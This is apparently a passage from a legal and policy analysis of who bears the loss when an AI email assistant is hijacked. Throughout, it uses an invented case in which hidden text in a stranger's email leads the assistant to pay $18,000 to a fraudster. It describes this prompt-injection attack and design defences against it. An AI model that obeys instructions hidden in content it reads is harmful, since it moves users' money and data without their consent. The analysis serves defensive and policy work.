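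Her lawyer would say that the attacker initiated the payment without authority, that she never gave him access, and that she got nothing from it. Two pieces of official guidance support this argument. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* treat a transfer as unauthorised if a fraudster tricks a consumer into revealing her login and then moves the money himself. The commentary on Regulation E also treats a cash withdrawal as unauthorised if a robber forces a customer to make it at a machine, even though she pressed the buttons.

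Her lawyer's reading seems better, because in both examples the criminal's role in causing the customer's act matters more under the law than the act itself. But a court could still prefer the bank's reading, since the attacker never held the login and the assistant did. The banks themselves are not confident, and their trade group, the Consumer Bankers Association, says the existing consumer rules have "an uncertain application" to payments by agents. Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, warned that AI agents could dramatically increase what banks owe under the regulation.

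### The same loss at the accounting firm

Regulation E covers only accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes. The firm's $18,000 therefore falls under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted. Under Article 4A, who bears the loss depends largely on whether the bank and the customer agreed on a security procedure, such as a password and a one-time code. If the procedure was commercially reasonable and the bank followed it in good faith, the bank can generally treat the payment order as the firm's, even if nobody at the firm authorised it.

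The firm can still shift the loss to the bank by proving that the order did not come from anyone it had entrusted with payments, or from anyone who got in through its own systems. That would be difficult, because the attacker got in through the firm's own assistant. The firm would do better to show that the bank skipped a step in the security procedure, or that the procedure was too weak for the kind of payments the firm makes.

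Article 4A is based on the assumption that a business can negotiate with its bank and watch its own accounts, but a firm of ten accountants may struggle to do so. The same email, on the same night, could therefore cost the private user $50 and the firm $18,000.

### Britain's refunds for people who were tricked

Regulation E does not help a consumer whom a fraudster deceives into making a payment herself. British law used to let banks decide whether to reimburse most such victims. Since 7 October 2024, payment firms have had to reimburse victims of authorised push payment (APP) scams, in which a customer sends money to a fraudster by bank transfer.

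The sending bank repays the victim up to £85,000 and may deduct an excess of up to £100. The receiving bank covers half the cost. Banks can refuse to repay customers who were grossly negligent, as Credit Connect's *£66m returned to APP scam victims* (2025) notes. The scheme protects individuals, small charities and microenterprises. A microenterprise has fewer than ten staff, so a British version of the ten-person accounting firm would not be covered.

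In the scheme's first 18 months, victims got back £316 million, or 88% of the money they lost in qualifying claims, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). Firms rejected about 3% of claims because the customer had taken too little care. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, gives a lower rate of 65%, up from 54% before the scheme. That rate includes losses the scheme does not cover, such as payments to cryptocurrency exchanges.

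Frontier Economics also estimates that losses to these scams fell by about 21% from their 2023 level, or £73 million a year. It could not separate the scheme's effect from other changes, but differences between firms suggest that the scheme contributed. Before the scheme, a bank that held a fraudster's account had little financial reason to look for him. After it began, the five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by between 52% and 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by 23% at most.

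UK Finance, which represents the banks, objects that the evaluation undercounts romance and investment scams, because victims often take months or years to report them. Frontier Economics compared scams before and after the change, but only those that victims reported within six months. The comparison is therefore fair for scams that victims report quickly, but the effect on those reported later is largely untested. Some fraud also seems to have moved to international payments, which the scheme does not cover. Losses on those payments rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025.

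The scheme assumes that the criminal deceived a person. The regulator defines an APP scam as one in which "a consumer is deceived into sending a payment". In the invented case, the criminal manipulated only software, so a British bank could argue that no such scam took place.

The user could then argue that the payment was unauthorised, which would normally entitle her to a refund by the end of the next business day under the Payment Services Regulations 2017. The bank would reply that she consented in advance when she told the assistant to pay her bills. Pinsent Masons gives the example of a user who sets an agent a budget of £100 a month but does not specifically authorise any one payment, so it is unclear which payments would be unauthorised. If the bank wins both arguments, the customer gets nothing, although she would probably have recovered her money if the criminal had stolen her password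 or lied to her directly.

Her best answer to the bank is that if the assistant's payment counts as hers, the trick behind it should count as a trick on her, and if the payment does not count as hers, she never authorised it. This argument is fair, but it might not succeed because courts do not always attribute an act and a state of mind to the same person.

An approval prompt would improve her position in Britain. If she had clicked "allow" on a false bill, the criminal would have deceived a consumer in the ordinary sense, and the scheme would probably cover her. In the United States, the same click could cost her the full $18,000 because she would have made the decision herself.

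Freshfields (2026) suggests that, without official guidance, the APP scheme may indicate how regulators would treat fraud through agents. In *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026), Ashfords says that one of the hardest cases is when manipulated web content leads an agent to choose a fraudulent merchant, since the payment may have passed every technical check. In July, HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) sought views on whether the rules on consent, authentication and liability need to change for payments by agents.

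### The new European rules

Current EU law requires a bank to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. In October 2026 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled in the case of a Polish customer who lost about €700 after typing her login into a copy of her bank's website. According to the court's press release, *Payment services* (2026), the bank had to refund her even if it alleged gross negligence, but it could then try to recover the money by proving the allegation.

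A new Payment Services Regulation will weaken that protection. Under the agreed text from the Council of the EU (2026), a bank with objective reasons to suspect gross negligence will have 15 business days to investigate before it pays or refuses. In exchange, consumers will gain a right to a full refund when a fraudster posing as their own bank persuades them to make a payment. This right does not apply when the fraudster poses as a supplier or a relative.

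Article 49 is the most useful provision for hijacked assistants. It treats a payment as unauthorised if a third party "initiated or modified" it without the customer's consent. Stolen logins are only one example in the text. A criminal who makes an assistant pay a false bill has arguably initiated a payment, and one who makes it change the account number on a genuine bill has arguably modified one. The bank must prove that the customer authorised the payment, and a correct login may not be enough.

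Article 60 allows a bank to charge a customer up to €50 when someone steals or misuses her login, but not if she had no way to detect this before the payment. That exception fits a zero-click attack well. The text's introduction also calls for a full refund when a bank fails to monitor transactions for fraud as required and a fraudulent payment goes through. Such monitoring ought to catch a payment like $18,000 sent to a new recipient in the middle of the night.

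None of this applies yet. The Council adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to none, according to Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026). The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) reports that a committee of the European Parliament approved the text on 1 December and that the final vote is due on 14 December. The regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, so it will not apply before autumn 2028. Meanwhile, many European customers bear most of their losses. In Ireland, customers bore €84 million of the €112.7 million lost to payment fraud in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Irish Central Bank Calls for Payment Safeguards as Fraud Losses Rise* (2026).

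### Recording what the customer agreed to

At present, the bank usually can't see what the customer told her agent to do, which makes many of these disputes harder to resolve. 11:FS's *Trust is the new infrastructure in agentic commerce* points out that an agent's purchase can look like any other online card payment, with little information about the agent or the limits on its authority.

Technology companies are trying to supply that information. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026) lists four major standards, all less than about a year old: x402, AP2, ACP and MPP. AP2, which Google introduced, records consent in "mandates", statements that the customer signs digitally. She signs the exact basket and price if she is present for the purchase, or limits set in advance, such as a flight under $600, if she is not. ACP, from OpenAI and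 Stripe, gives the agent a payment token that works only for a particular merchant and amount. Visa's protocol instead lets a merchant distinguish a recognised agent from an unknown bot.

A signature on the exact purchase would be strong protection against a hijacked agent, if the agent can't sign for the customer. But it also brings back the approval prompt, which people often accept without paying attention. A signature on limits only proves that the customer accepted the limits. If she had allowed her assistant to pay any bill under $20,000, the bank could use that record as evidence that the $18,000 payment was within the assistant's authority. A mandate restricted to named suppliers would protect her much better.

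The card networks have not yet written separate rules on who bears the loss when a purchase by an agent is disputed. Chargeflow, which sells software for handling disputes, reports that Visa's rules of 24 October 2026 added duties for agent platforms but no special dispute rules. According to Shaping Tomorrow's *Know Your Agent* (2026), agents' purchases therefore fall under the rules for transactions in which the merchant never sees the card, and liability does not shift away from the merchant. Under those rules, the merchant usually bears the loss when a cardholder successfully disputes a payment as fraudulent.

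This could reverse the result for the $6,000 of laptops. The firm would probably have to pay a shop that had sold them on credit. If the assistant had used the firm's credit card instead, federal law would generally limit the firm's liability for unauthorised use to $50, even on a business card, and the card issuer could try to take the money back from the shop. The shop would argue that the assistant had at least apparent authority, which would remove the $50 limit. Customers have less chance of recovering payments made through x402, because these are mostly in stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency, and there is no card network to reverse them.

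Senior figures at British online retailers also disagree about who would be liable for a disputed £2,000 purchase by an agent. In a survey of 100 of them, 24% said it would depend on the circumstances, according to Retail Gazette's *UK retailers raise severe concerns over rising agentic AI shopping risks*.

### Whether refunds make customers careless

The EU's legislators declined to require refunds for every fraud partly because they feared "moral hazard and a reduction in the customer's vigilance". The concern is reasonable, since people who expect a refund have less reason to check a payment. The British scheme provides the best available evidence on whether they check less.

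Frontier Economics found no evidence that customers had become less cautious. Scam payments fell from about 39,600 a month to 34,700, although they rose again in spring and summer 2025, mainly in low-value purchase scams. Firms rejected only 0.5% of claims by value after confirming that the customer had lied about being a victim. In the regulator's survey of more than 1,500 adults, reimbursed victims reported feeling more vigilant, according to FF News' *International Fraud Awareness Week*. That result deserves little weight, because few people would tell a regulator that a refund had made them careless.

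The other evidence is weaker than it looks. The main measure of carelessness is the share of claims that banks reject for it, but banks told Frontier Economics that the standard was hard to apply even when they thought a customer had been careless, so this measure may be too low. Only 24% of consumers knew about the scheme in January 2025. People can't become careless because of a refund they have never heard of, so carelessness could still increase as more of them learn about it.

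Moral hazard is a much weaker objection to refunds for zero-click attacks, because the customer can't stop them by being vigilant. The prospect of a refund could still make her less careful when she sets up the assistant, and she might not set a payment cap, for example. Leaving her with the first $50 or £100 of the loss would preserve some incentive to set one, though not much.

Refunds could have a worse effect on vendors. The British scheme seems to have worked because it charged banks that could stop the fraud, including those holding the criminals' accounts. A bank can question an unusual payment, but it can't make an email assistant ignore a stranger's instructions. If the bank refunds the $18,000 and cannot recover it from the vendor, the vendor saves money by leaving out the $3 control and bears none of the loss. The new EU regulation envisages banks recovering refunds from some online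 platforms that fail to remove fraudulent content, but it leaves claims against other companies to national law.

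## Why software makers have rarely paid, and what is changing

The customer, or the bank if it has refunded her, may try to recover the $18,000 loss from the company that supplied the assistant. Software makers have sold faulty programs for decades and have seldom paid for the damage. In the United States, a claimant usually has to get past the licence terms, a rule against recovering purely financial losses in tort, and doubt about whether software is a product.

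### What the licence takes away

Most software comes with a licence, a contract in which the customer gives up many of her claims. It typically disclaims any promise that the program will work, excludes indirect losses from a failure, and caps any remaining liability, often at the price of the software.

American courts generally enforce such terms, even when the maker knew about the fault. In 1993 a construction company, M.A. Mortenson, used a program from Timberline Software to prepare a bid, and a bug made the bid $1.95 million too low. Timberline knew of the bug and had already sent a corrected version to some other customers. In 2000 the Washington Supreme Court held Mortenson to a licence that limited its claim to the price of the program.

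Suppose the email assistant costs $20 a month and its terms cap liability at a year's fees, a common formula. The owner of the accounting firm could then recover $240 of her $18,000. She could argue that the cap is unconscionable (grossly unfair), but businesses seldom win that argument.

English courts are more willing to strike down a cap on liability. When a company deals on its own standard terms, they enforce the cap only if it is reasonable. In one case from the 1990s, a faulty program from International Computers Limited led St Albans council to overestimate its population and set a local tax too low. The contract capped the company's liability at £100,000, which the courts held unreasonable, partly because the company carried £50 million of insurance.

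### Losses of money alone

The economic loss rule stops most claimants from using tort law to recover money they lost because of a product that caused no injury or damage to other property. If a ladder breaks under a painter and he breaks his arm, he can sue its maker in tort. If it breaks before he climbs it and he loses a day's pay, he has to rely on his contract with the shop.

One reason for the rule is that buyers and sellers can divide business risks in their contract and adjust the price, and a tort claim would upset that bargain. Another is that financial losses can spread almost without limit. When a gas leak drove thousands of people from their homes near Los Angeles in 2015, local businesses lost customers. The California Supreme Court held in 2019 that the businesses could not recover their lost income from the gas company in negligence.

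The accounting firm has a contract with its vendor, so a court would probably hold the firm to that contract and its $240 cap. This is hard to justify as respect for a bargain, because a ten-person firm accepts such terms on a web page and cannot change them. The firm's clients have no contract with the vendor, but the vendor could argue that it had no duty to protect them from financial loss. American courts have disagreed in data-breach cases about whether the theft of personal information is a different kind of injury from financial loss.

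### Delta's suit against CrowdStrike

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed more than 8 million Windows computers. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights and estimated its losses at about $500 million. In its complaint to a Georgia court, Delta Air Lines (2024) tried nearly every available legal means of getting around the contract. Its claims included breach of contract, fraud, gross negligence, computer trespass and strict liability for a defective product.

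Delta's contract with CrowdStrike was a serious obstacle to its lawsuit. According to CrowdStrike's summary, quoted in CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*, the two companies had limited their liability and excluded "indirect, incidental, punitive, or consequential damages of any kind". That exclusion arguably covers most of the cost of cancelled flights.

Delta dropped its product claim before Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe ruled in May 2025. She applied the economic loss rule to much of what remained. She wrote that Delta and CrowdStrike were "successful, sophisticated business entities" and could have agreed to avoid the rule, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*.

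In the tort claims that survived, Delta alleges more than an ordinary mistake. According to The Star's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025), Delta could pursue claims for gross negligence and computer trespass, as well as a narrowed claim that CrowdStrike had fraudulently promised not to put an "unauthorized back door" into Delta's computers. The gross negligence claim rests on Delta's allegation that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer. CrowdStrike's lawyer predicted that the judge would find no merit in the case or limit damages to the "single-digit millions of dollars".

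The accounting firm would therefore need evidence of more than a gap in the vendor's defences. Evidence that the vendor had never tested its assistant on an email containing hidden text would resemble what Delta alleges. Computer trespass would be harder to prove because it requires use of a computer without authority, and the firm had given the assistant access to everything it used.

Passengers who sued CrowdStrike did worse. Bloomberg Tax's *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage* reports that Judge Robert Pitman dismissed their case because a federal law deregulating the airlines overrode their claims. He reasoned that liability would give security vendors an incentive to change their practices for airlines. Supporters of software liability want that kind of effect, but his ruling rests on a statute about air travel and gives little guidance on claims by other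 third parties.

### Whether an AI application is a product

Under product liability, a claimant would not have to prove carelessness, but courts have traditionally hesitated to treat software as a product, as Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* describes the doctrine as covering tangible products, not services. An email assistant can easily look like a service because the vendor runs it on its own servers and charges by the month.

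Courts also distinguish a product from the ideas it conveys. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who had relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, eaten poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. The judges held that the information in the book was not a product, but suggested that software might be one when it fails to work as designed.

A federal judge in Florida made a similar distinction in the leading AI case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide after using chatbots on the Character.AI app. In May 2025 the judge allowed her product liability claims to proceed. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn's summary of the ruling, the app is a product as long as the alleged defect arises from its design and not from ideas or expressions within it.

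Character.AI and Google agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle *Garcia* and several other families' suits, with no admission of liability in the court filings, according to Fortune (2026). The judge then dismissed the case, according to Mealey's *Family Settles AI Chatbot Negligence Suit Against Character Technologies* (2026). No appeal court will therefore review the *Garcia* ruling, which one trial judge made before anyone had tested the evidence, and other courts may decline to follow it.

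*Garcia* is part of a wider trend. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes the case as applying the reasoning from the large social media cases to a chatbot. In those cases, plaintiffs challenged design choices such as endless scrolling, and the companies replied that they provided services rather than products. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. Negligence claims do not depend on whether software is a product, so plaintiffs can also use them to challenge its design.

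*Garcia* would help someone suing over a hijacked assistant, because she would be objecting to the vendor's design, which let one program both read strangers' emails and pay bills. But *Garcia* alone would not get her $18,000 back, because the economic loss rule also applies to product liability and she lost only money. Garcia's suit was over the death of her son.

### The federal plan of 2023

In March 2023 the Biden administration proposed to remove some of these barriers. Its National Cybersecurity Strategy called for shifting liability to software companies that fail to take reasonable precautions, arguing that responsibility should lie with those best able to prevent harm, an idea close to that of the least-cost avoider. The administration promised to work with Congress on a law that would stop powerful software makers from disclaiming all liability by contract. Companies that followed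 recognised methods of secure development would have had a safe harbour, or protection from some lawsuits.

Congress never passed such a law, and the administration left office in January 2025. In June 2025, President Trump cancelled a plan to make federal software suppliers submit evidence of secure development. In January 2026, the White House budget office let each agency decide whether to require even a signed statement. A 2025 Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, would revive part of the idea by classifying AI systems as products.

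### What the new European directive changes

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) settles the question that *Garcia* left open by treating software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or the vendor's servers, and holding its maker strictly liable if it is defective. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 rules.

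That date is less clear-cut for software, because an update that substantially modifies a product makes it a new one. If an assistant launched in 2025 could only sort mail and a 2027 update lets it pay bills, the new rules would probably apply from the update.

The injured person can claim against the vendor. She can also claim against the developer if the AI model is a defective component, in which case each is liable for the whole amount. The developer has a defence if the fault lies in the vendor's design, so it might argue that its model was adequate and that the vendor connected it to too many systems. A deployer is not liable under the directive merely for using the product. If the vendor is outside the EU, its EU importer or authorised representative is also liable.

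A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the maker presented the product, how people would foreseeably use it, its ability to keep learning, and any cybersecurity requirements relevant to safety. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a vendor could not escape liability simply by publishing a notice about prompt injection.

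Under the directive, if a criminal exploits a weakness that makes the product defective, the maker remains just as liable to the victim. Her own negligence can reduce that liability, for instance if she failed to install an update that would have prevented the damage. No contract term can exclude or limit her claim, so the $240 cap would have no effect.

She must still prove the defect, the damage and the connection between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the vendor to disclose what it has, in a form she can understand if that is proportionate. The court will presume that the product is defective in any of the following situations:

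- the vendor does not disclose the evidence as ordered
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage
- the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use

Even without one of these, the court must presume a defect or a causal link if she shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for her to prove. The directive lists machine learning as an example of such complexity, and she does not have to explain how the AI works. The vendor may rebut any of these presumptions.

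### The losses it leaves out

These rules would remove two obstacles found in American law, licence terms and doubt about software's status. But the EU has kept a rule very similar to the economic loss rule. The directive compensates only death and personal injury, damage to property, the destruction or corruption of data, and the losses that result from these. Under the directive, pure economic loss and privacy infringements should not by themselves trigger liability.

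The private user's claim for her $18,000 is therefore doubtful. She could argue that money is property, but a bank balance is legally a debt the bank owes her, and the transfer did not damage or destroy any object she owned. A court would probably call this pure economic loss. She would have a much better claim if the hijacked assistant had deleted her family photographs and she had no backup.

The accounting firm's claim fails earlier, because only natural persons, not companies, can seek compensation. Even a self-employed accountant could not claim for property she used only in her practice, or for the destruction of client files. The table applies the directive to the invented case and some variations.

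| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Private user's $18,000 | Probably not | Pure economic loss |
| Private user's deleted photographs | Yes, unless she can restore them free of charge | Destruction of private data |
| Accounting firm's $18,000 | No | The firm is a company |
| Accounting firm's deleted client files | No | Professional data |
| Clients' stolen tax records | No | A leak is a privacy infringement |
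| A client's medically recognised psychological injury from the leak | Possibly | Personal injury |

The clients keep their separate right to compensation under the GDPR, and the directive does not affect contract or negligence claims under national law. The directive is most likely to matter for agents that control physical things or private files, such as one that a criminal tricks into switching off the heating in a sick person's home.

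The directive does not apply in Britain, which still uses the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which Parliament based on the EU's older rules. Britain's Law Commission has been reviewing whether that Act suits software and AI.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, sets security duties for makers of hardware and software that connect to a device or network. A maker must assess the risks, choose secure default settings and release the product without known exploitable vulnerabilities. It must then handle vulnerabilities for a support period, normally at least five years.

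Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting, with an early warning to the authorities within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. The other main duties start on 11 December 2027. The most serious breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act does not itself provide compensation for victims, but a breach of its security requirements could support the presumption of a defect under the liability directive. Few of those requirements will apply before December 2027. The Act covers a phone app together with the vendor's servers that make the app work, but it may not cover agents that customers use only through a browser.

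Regulators will also have to decide what counts as a known vulnerability in a language model. EchoLeak was a specific flaw with a catalogue number that Microsoft could fix. If models' general tendency to follow injected instructions also counts, a vendor that acknowledges it could hardly certify that its product has no known exploitable vulnerability. The sensible reading is probably that vendors must fix specific weaknesses as they emerge and design their products to contain the general tendency.

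### A flaw that nobody can fully remove

Vendors will similarly argue that if nobody can build a model immune to prompt injection, an assistant cannot be defective merely because it lacks that immunity.

American law accepts this reasoning for some products. An influential 1965 commentary on strict liability describes "unavoidably unsafe" products, such as the early rabies vaccine, which sometimes did serious damage when the disease was almost always fatal. Under the commentary, such a product is not defective if the maker prepares it properly and gives adequate warnings. Courts have applied the idea mostly to medicines, where the patient's alternative may be death, whereas the owner could have paid her own bills instead of using the assistant.

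For other products, American courts mainly use two tests of defective design. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. California reserves this test for failures that people can judge from everyday experience, such as a car exploding while stopped at a traffic light. An AI agent sending $18,000 to a stranger because of an instruction in an email looks like a failure of that kind. The vendor would reply that the public has no settled expectations of AI agents yet, and that its warnings should have lowered any expectations people did have. An American jury might accept this, but the European directive rules out the argument about warnings.

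Under the risk-utility test, the claimant usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. The test compares costs and benefits much as the Hand formula does. It is difficult for the vendor because an assistant's design includes more than its model. In 2011, for example, a federal appeals court upheld a $1.5 million award to a man injured by a table saw. Nobody can make a blade that cuts wood and is harmless to fingers, but his expert had shown that a saw could stop its blade when it touched skin.

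The most obvious alternative is to give the assistant narrower access, with ordinary software outside the model enforcing fixed lists of approved payees and file recipients.

Another option is to separate reading the email from acting on it. One model, with no access to accounts or files, would read the stranger's email and fill in fixed fields such as the payee, the amount and the due date. Ordinary software would check those fields against the firm's records. A second model, which can take actions, would receive only the checked fields, so the hidden sentence would not reach it. An attacker could still put a false amount in a believable invoice, as in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, but a check against approved suppliers and past bills would have caught the invented payment.

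The vendor can fairly answer that both designs make the assistant less useful, since it could no longer pay new suppliers overnight. The claimant would then have to show that the assistant would keep most of its usefulness, perhaps because it could hold only the first payment to each new supplier until morning. If the vendor had already adopted every sensible limit and an unusual attack still succeeded, an American claim based on this test would probably fail.

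In Europe the vendor might instead use the defence that scientific knowledge at the time it supplied the product did not allow anyone to discover the defect. A company that has warned the public about prompt injection can't make that argument. The lack of a complete fix is irrelevant, because the defence depends on whether the defect could be discovered. Member states may withdraw the defence for particular kinds of product.

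An English court reached that result under the older European rules in 2001. More than a hundred patients had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but for much of the period they had no test to identify the infected bags. Mr Justice Burton held that the infected blood was defective because the public was entitled to expect clean blood, and that the defence was unavailable once the risk was known. He also refused to consider whether anyone could have avoided the risk. Later English judges have instead treated avoidability as a relevant circumstance, so a vendor would have some room to argue that the risk was unavoidable.

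A vendor that admits its model will always be susceptible to injected instructions probably harms its case more than it helps it, because an engineer who knows that a part will sometimes fail has a strong reason to limit the damage. This susceptibility may not make the model defective, since every model has it to some degree. But an assistant that gives such a model unrestricted power to move money is much harder to defend.

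### How contracts move the loss

Where the European directive doesn't apply, vendors can still use contracts to shift much of the risk to their customers. Anthropic's consumer terms call what its agents do "Actions" and forbid customers to use them to "obtain unauthorized access to any system or information". ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such terms, quotes another clause: "You should not rely on any Outputs or Actions without independently confirming their accuracy." A customer can check a draft letter before sending it, but she can hardly do the same for a payment that her agent made while she slept.

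The tracker ConductAtlas interprets Anthropic's terms as making users fully responsible for the consequences of an agent's actions, though the terms don't use that wording and ConductAtlas describes the law as unsettled. Consumers in the EU and Britain can challenge unfair terms, so the clause may be less enforceable there than in the United States.

Business contracts often include indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses or legal bills. AI vendors commonly indemnify business customers against copyright claims over their models' output. The accounting firm would benefit far more from an indemnity for the actions of a hijacked agent, but a small customer has little power to obtain one. Some indemnities protect the vendor instead. If the firm had agreed to cover claims arising from its use of the assistant, its clients might sue the vendor, and the vendor could then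 make the firm pay.

Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its stock market debut that customers and users may bring claims over rogue agents, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (September 2026). It also said that the caps in its contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate" against such claims, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. Anthropic said it is unsettled whether an agent's actions count as a product, a service or something else, and when they bind whoever deployed the agent.

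These statements are not admissions, because companies selling shares must disclose their risks. They also have good reason to include remote ones, since investors may sue over a risk left out. In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Ortutay (2026) counted 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page public filing in October. Still, a company's warnings about weaknesses in its own caps are credible, because it drafts the caps and employs lawyers to defend them.

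Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, rejected the idea of agents that "break loose" on their own and suggested that liability would fall on the developers or users who instruct them, the Free Press Journal reports. But he questioned whether an innocent user should be held responsible for a result that nobody foresaw.

### What insurers will cover

Insurance could spread these losses, but insurers have begun to exclude them. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general business liability policies. The exclusions were written by Verisk, which drafts policy forms for the industry. The insurer W.R. Berkley has drafted a broader "absolute" exclusion that applies to almost any use of AI, for policies that protect directors and professionals. If the accounting firm's professional policy contained such a clause,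 the firm might not be covered if its clients sued over the tax records.

The firm's own $18,000 loss would fall under a crime or cyber policy, if it had one. These policies often distinguish computer fraud, in which a criminal manipulates a system, from social engineering, in which the criminal deceives an employee, and they may pay much less for social engineering. A hijacked assistant fits computer fraud better, since nobody at the firm was deceived. The insurer might argue that the assistant had permission to make payments and that no one broke into anything.

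Even when a policy covers the kind of event that occurred, the parties can dispute the amount owed. United Airlines also claimed for losses from the CrowdStrike outage, and Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports that a cyber insurer has refused to pay. The insurer told a federal court in Illinois that other parties had already compensated the airline in full.

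## The policy options compared

Under current American law, the owner of the accounting firm would probably recover $240 of her $18,000 from the vendor. Several of the rules that politicians and campaign groups drafted in 2026 about harm from AI agents would not help her, because the drafters were thinking of agents that hack companies or disasters that kill a hundred people.

A rule for her kind of loss should meet four tests. It should put pressure on whoever can prevent the harm, which here means mainly the vendor and then the deployer. It should return the victim's money. It should let her prove her case without spending more than she lost, which is difficult when an $18,000 claim depends on how someone else's software works. And it should not drive useful agents off the market or favour large firms for reasons unrelated to safety. These tests conflict, since making claims easier to prove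 also raises vendors' costs.

None of the American proposals described here had become law by early December 2026. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### Leaving it to the courts

The White House prefers to rely on existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, 2026). David Sacks, who used to run AI policy at the White House, agrees. The administration has also applied some informal pressure. On 29 September, AI executives signed a commitment to safety values that President Trump called "morally binding" (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). In October, a new White House body, the Super Intelligence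 Force, told AI firms to report incidents and repair any harm.

There is a decent case for waiting to legislate. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that the common law is flexible enough to apply old principles to new situations. A statute that describes the agents of 2026 may also fit those of 2029 badly. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) is a draft federal law that would reinforce the common law as a means of governing AI and hold off, for three years, what Ball considers a patchwork of precautionary rules.

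But the United States mostly lacks the rule Bessent describes. Software makers are seldom liable for what they build, because of their licence terms and the economic loss rule. Stanciuc reports that Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, fears an agent might do something for which a person could be prosecuted, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) later called for changes that would make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct. He was writing about rogue agents, and a hijacked assistant is an easier case because vendors have published warnings about hijacking. Even so, existing law gives vendors more reason to improve their contracts than their software.

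The policy also doesn't specify which companies count as Bessent's "creators." Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects conflicts over who pays. In the invented case, the developer and the vendor could each say the other is responsible.

### Treating AI as a product by statute

The US Senate's *AI LEAD Act* would remove most of the barriers that the owner faces. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it on 29 September 2025, and it has gone no further. A claimant could win by proving any one of four things:

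- the developer was careless in designing the product
- the developer was careless in its instructions or warnings
- the product broke an express promise
- the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous when the developer sold or distributed it

The bill would impose strict liability even on a developer that had "exercised all possible care". Its definition of "developer" covers anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system, so it includes both the vendor and the company that trained the model.

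The bill's definition of harm includes financial injury, so the economic loss rule would not bar a claim for the $18,000. The bill would also make contract terms that unreasonably limit liability unenforceable, which would probably void the $240 cap. A court could infer a defect from the circumstances if defects ordinarily cause that kind of incident and nothing else was the sole cause. The vendor would blame the criminal, but the criminal's email worked only because the assistant followed its instructions. A successful claimant could recover reasonable legal fees, and thousands of people hit by the same email could sue together, which would make it much more practical to sue when one person's loss is smaller than an expert's bill.

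The vendor would keep some defences. In a claim about careless design, the user would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The vendor would not have to warn of a risk that is obvious to an ordinary user, but a risk from text that no user can see is not obvious. It would also not be strictly liable for harm caused solely by a deployer's unauthorised changes to the product.

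The bill's drafting has gaps. Jamie Lanphear of the law firm Reed Smith, writing on a blog by lawyers who defend manufacturers, asks what counts as a defect in software. The answer is unclear because the bill's alternative-design requirement applies to negligence claims but doesn't clearly extend to strict liability. A claimant would choose strict liability, and the vendor would argue that the requirement must apply to both.

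Another gap in the bill could prevent the accounting firm from suing. The bill's headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer", but the clause on who may sue lists government lawyers, individuals and classes of individuals. If courts read "individual" in its usual sense, the firm could not sue, though the private user could still claim her $18,000.

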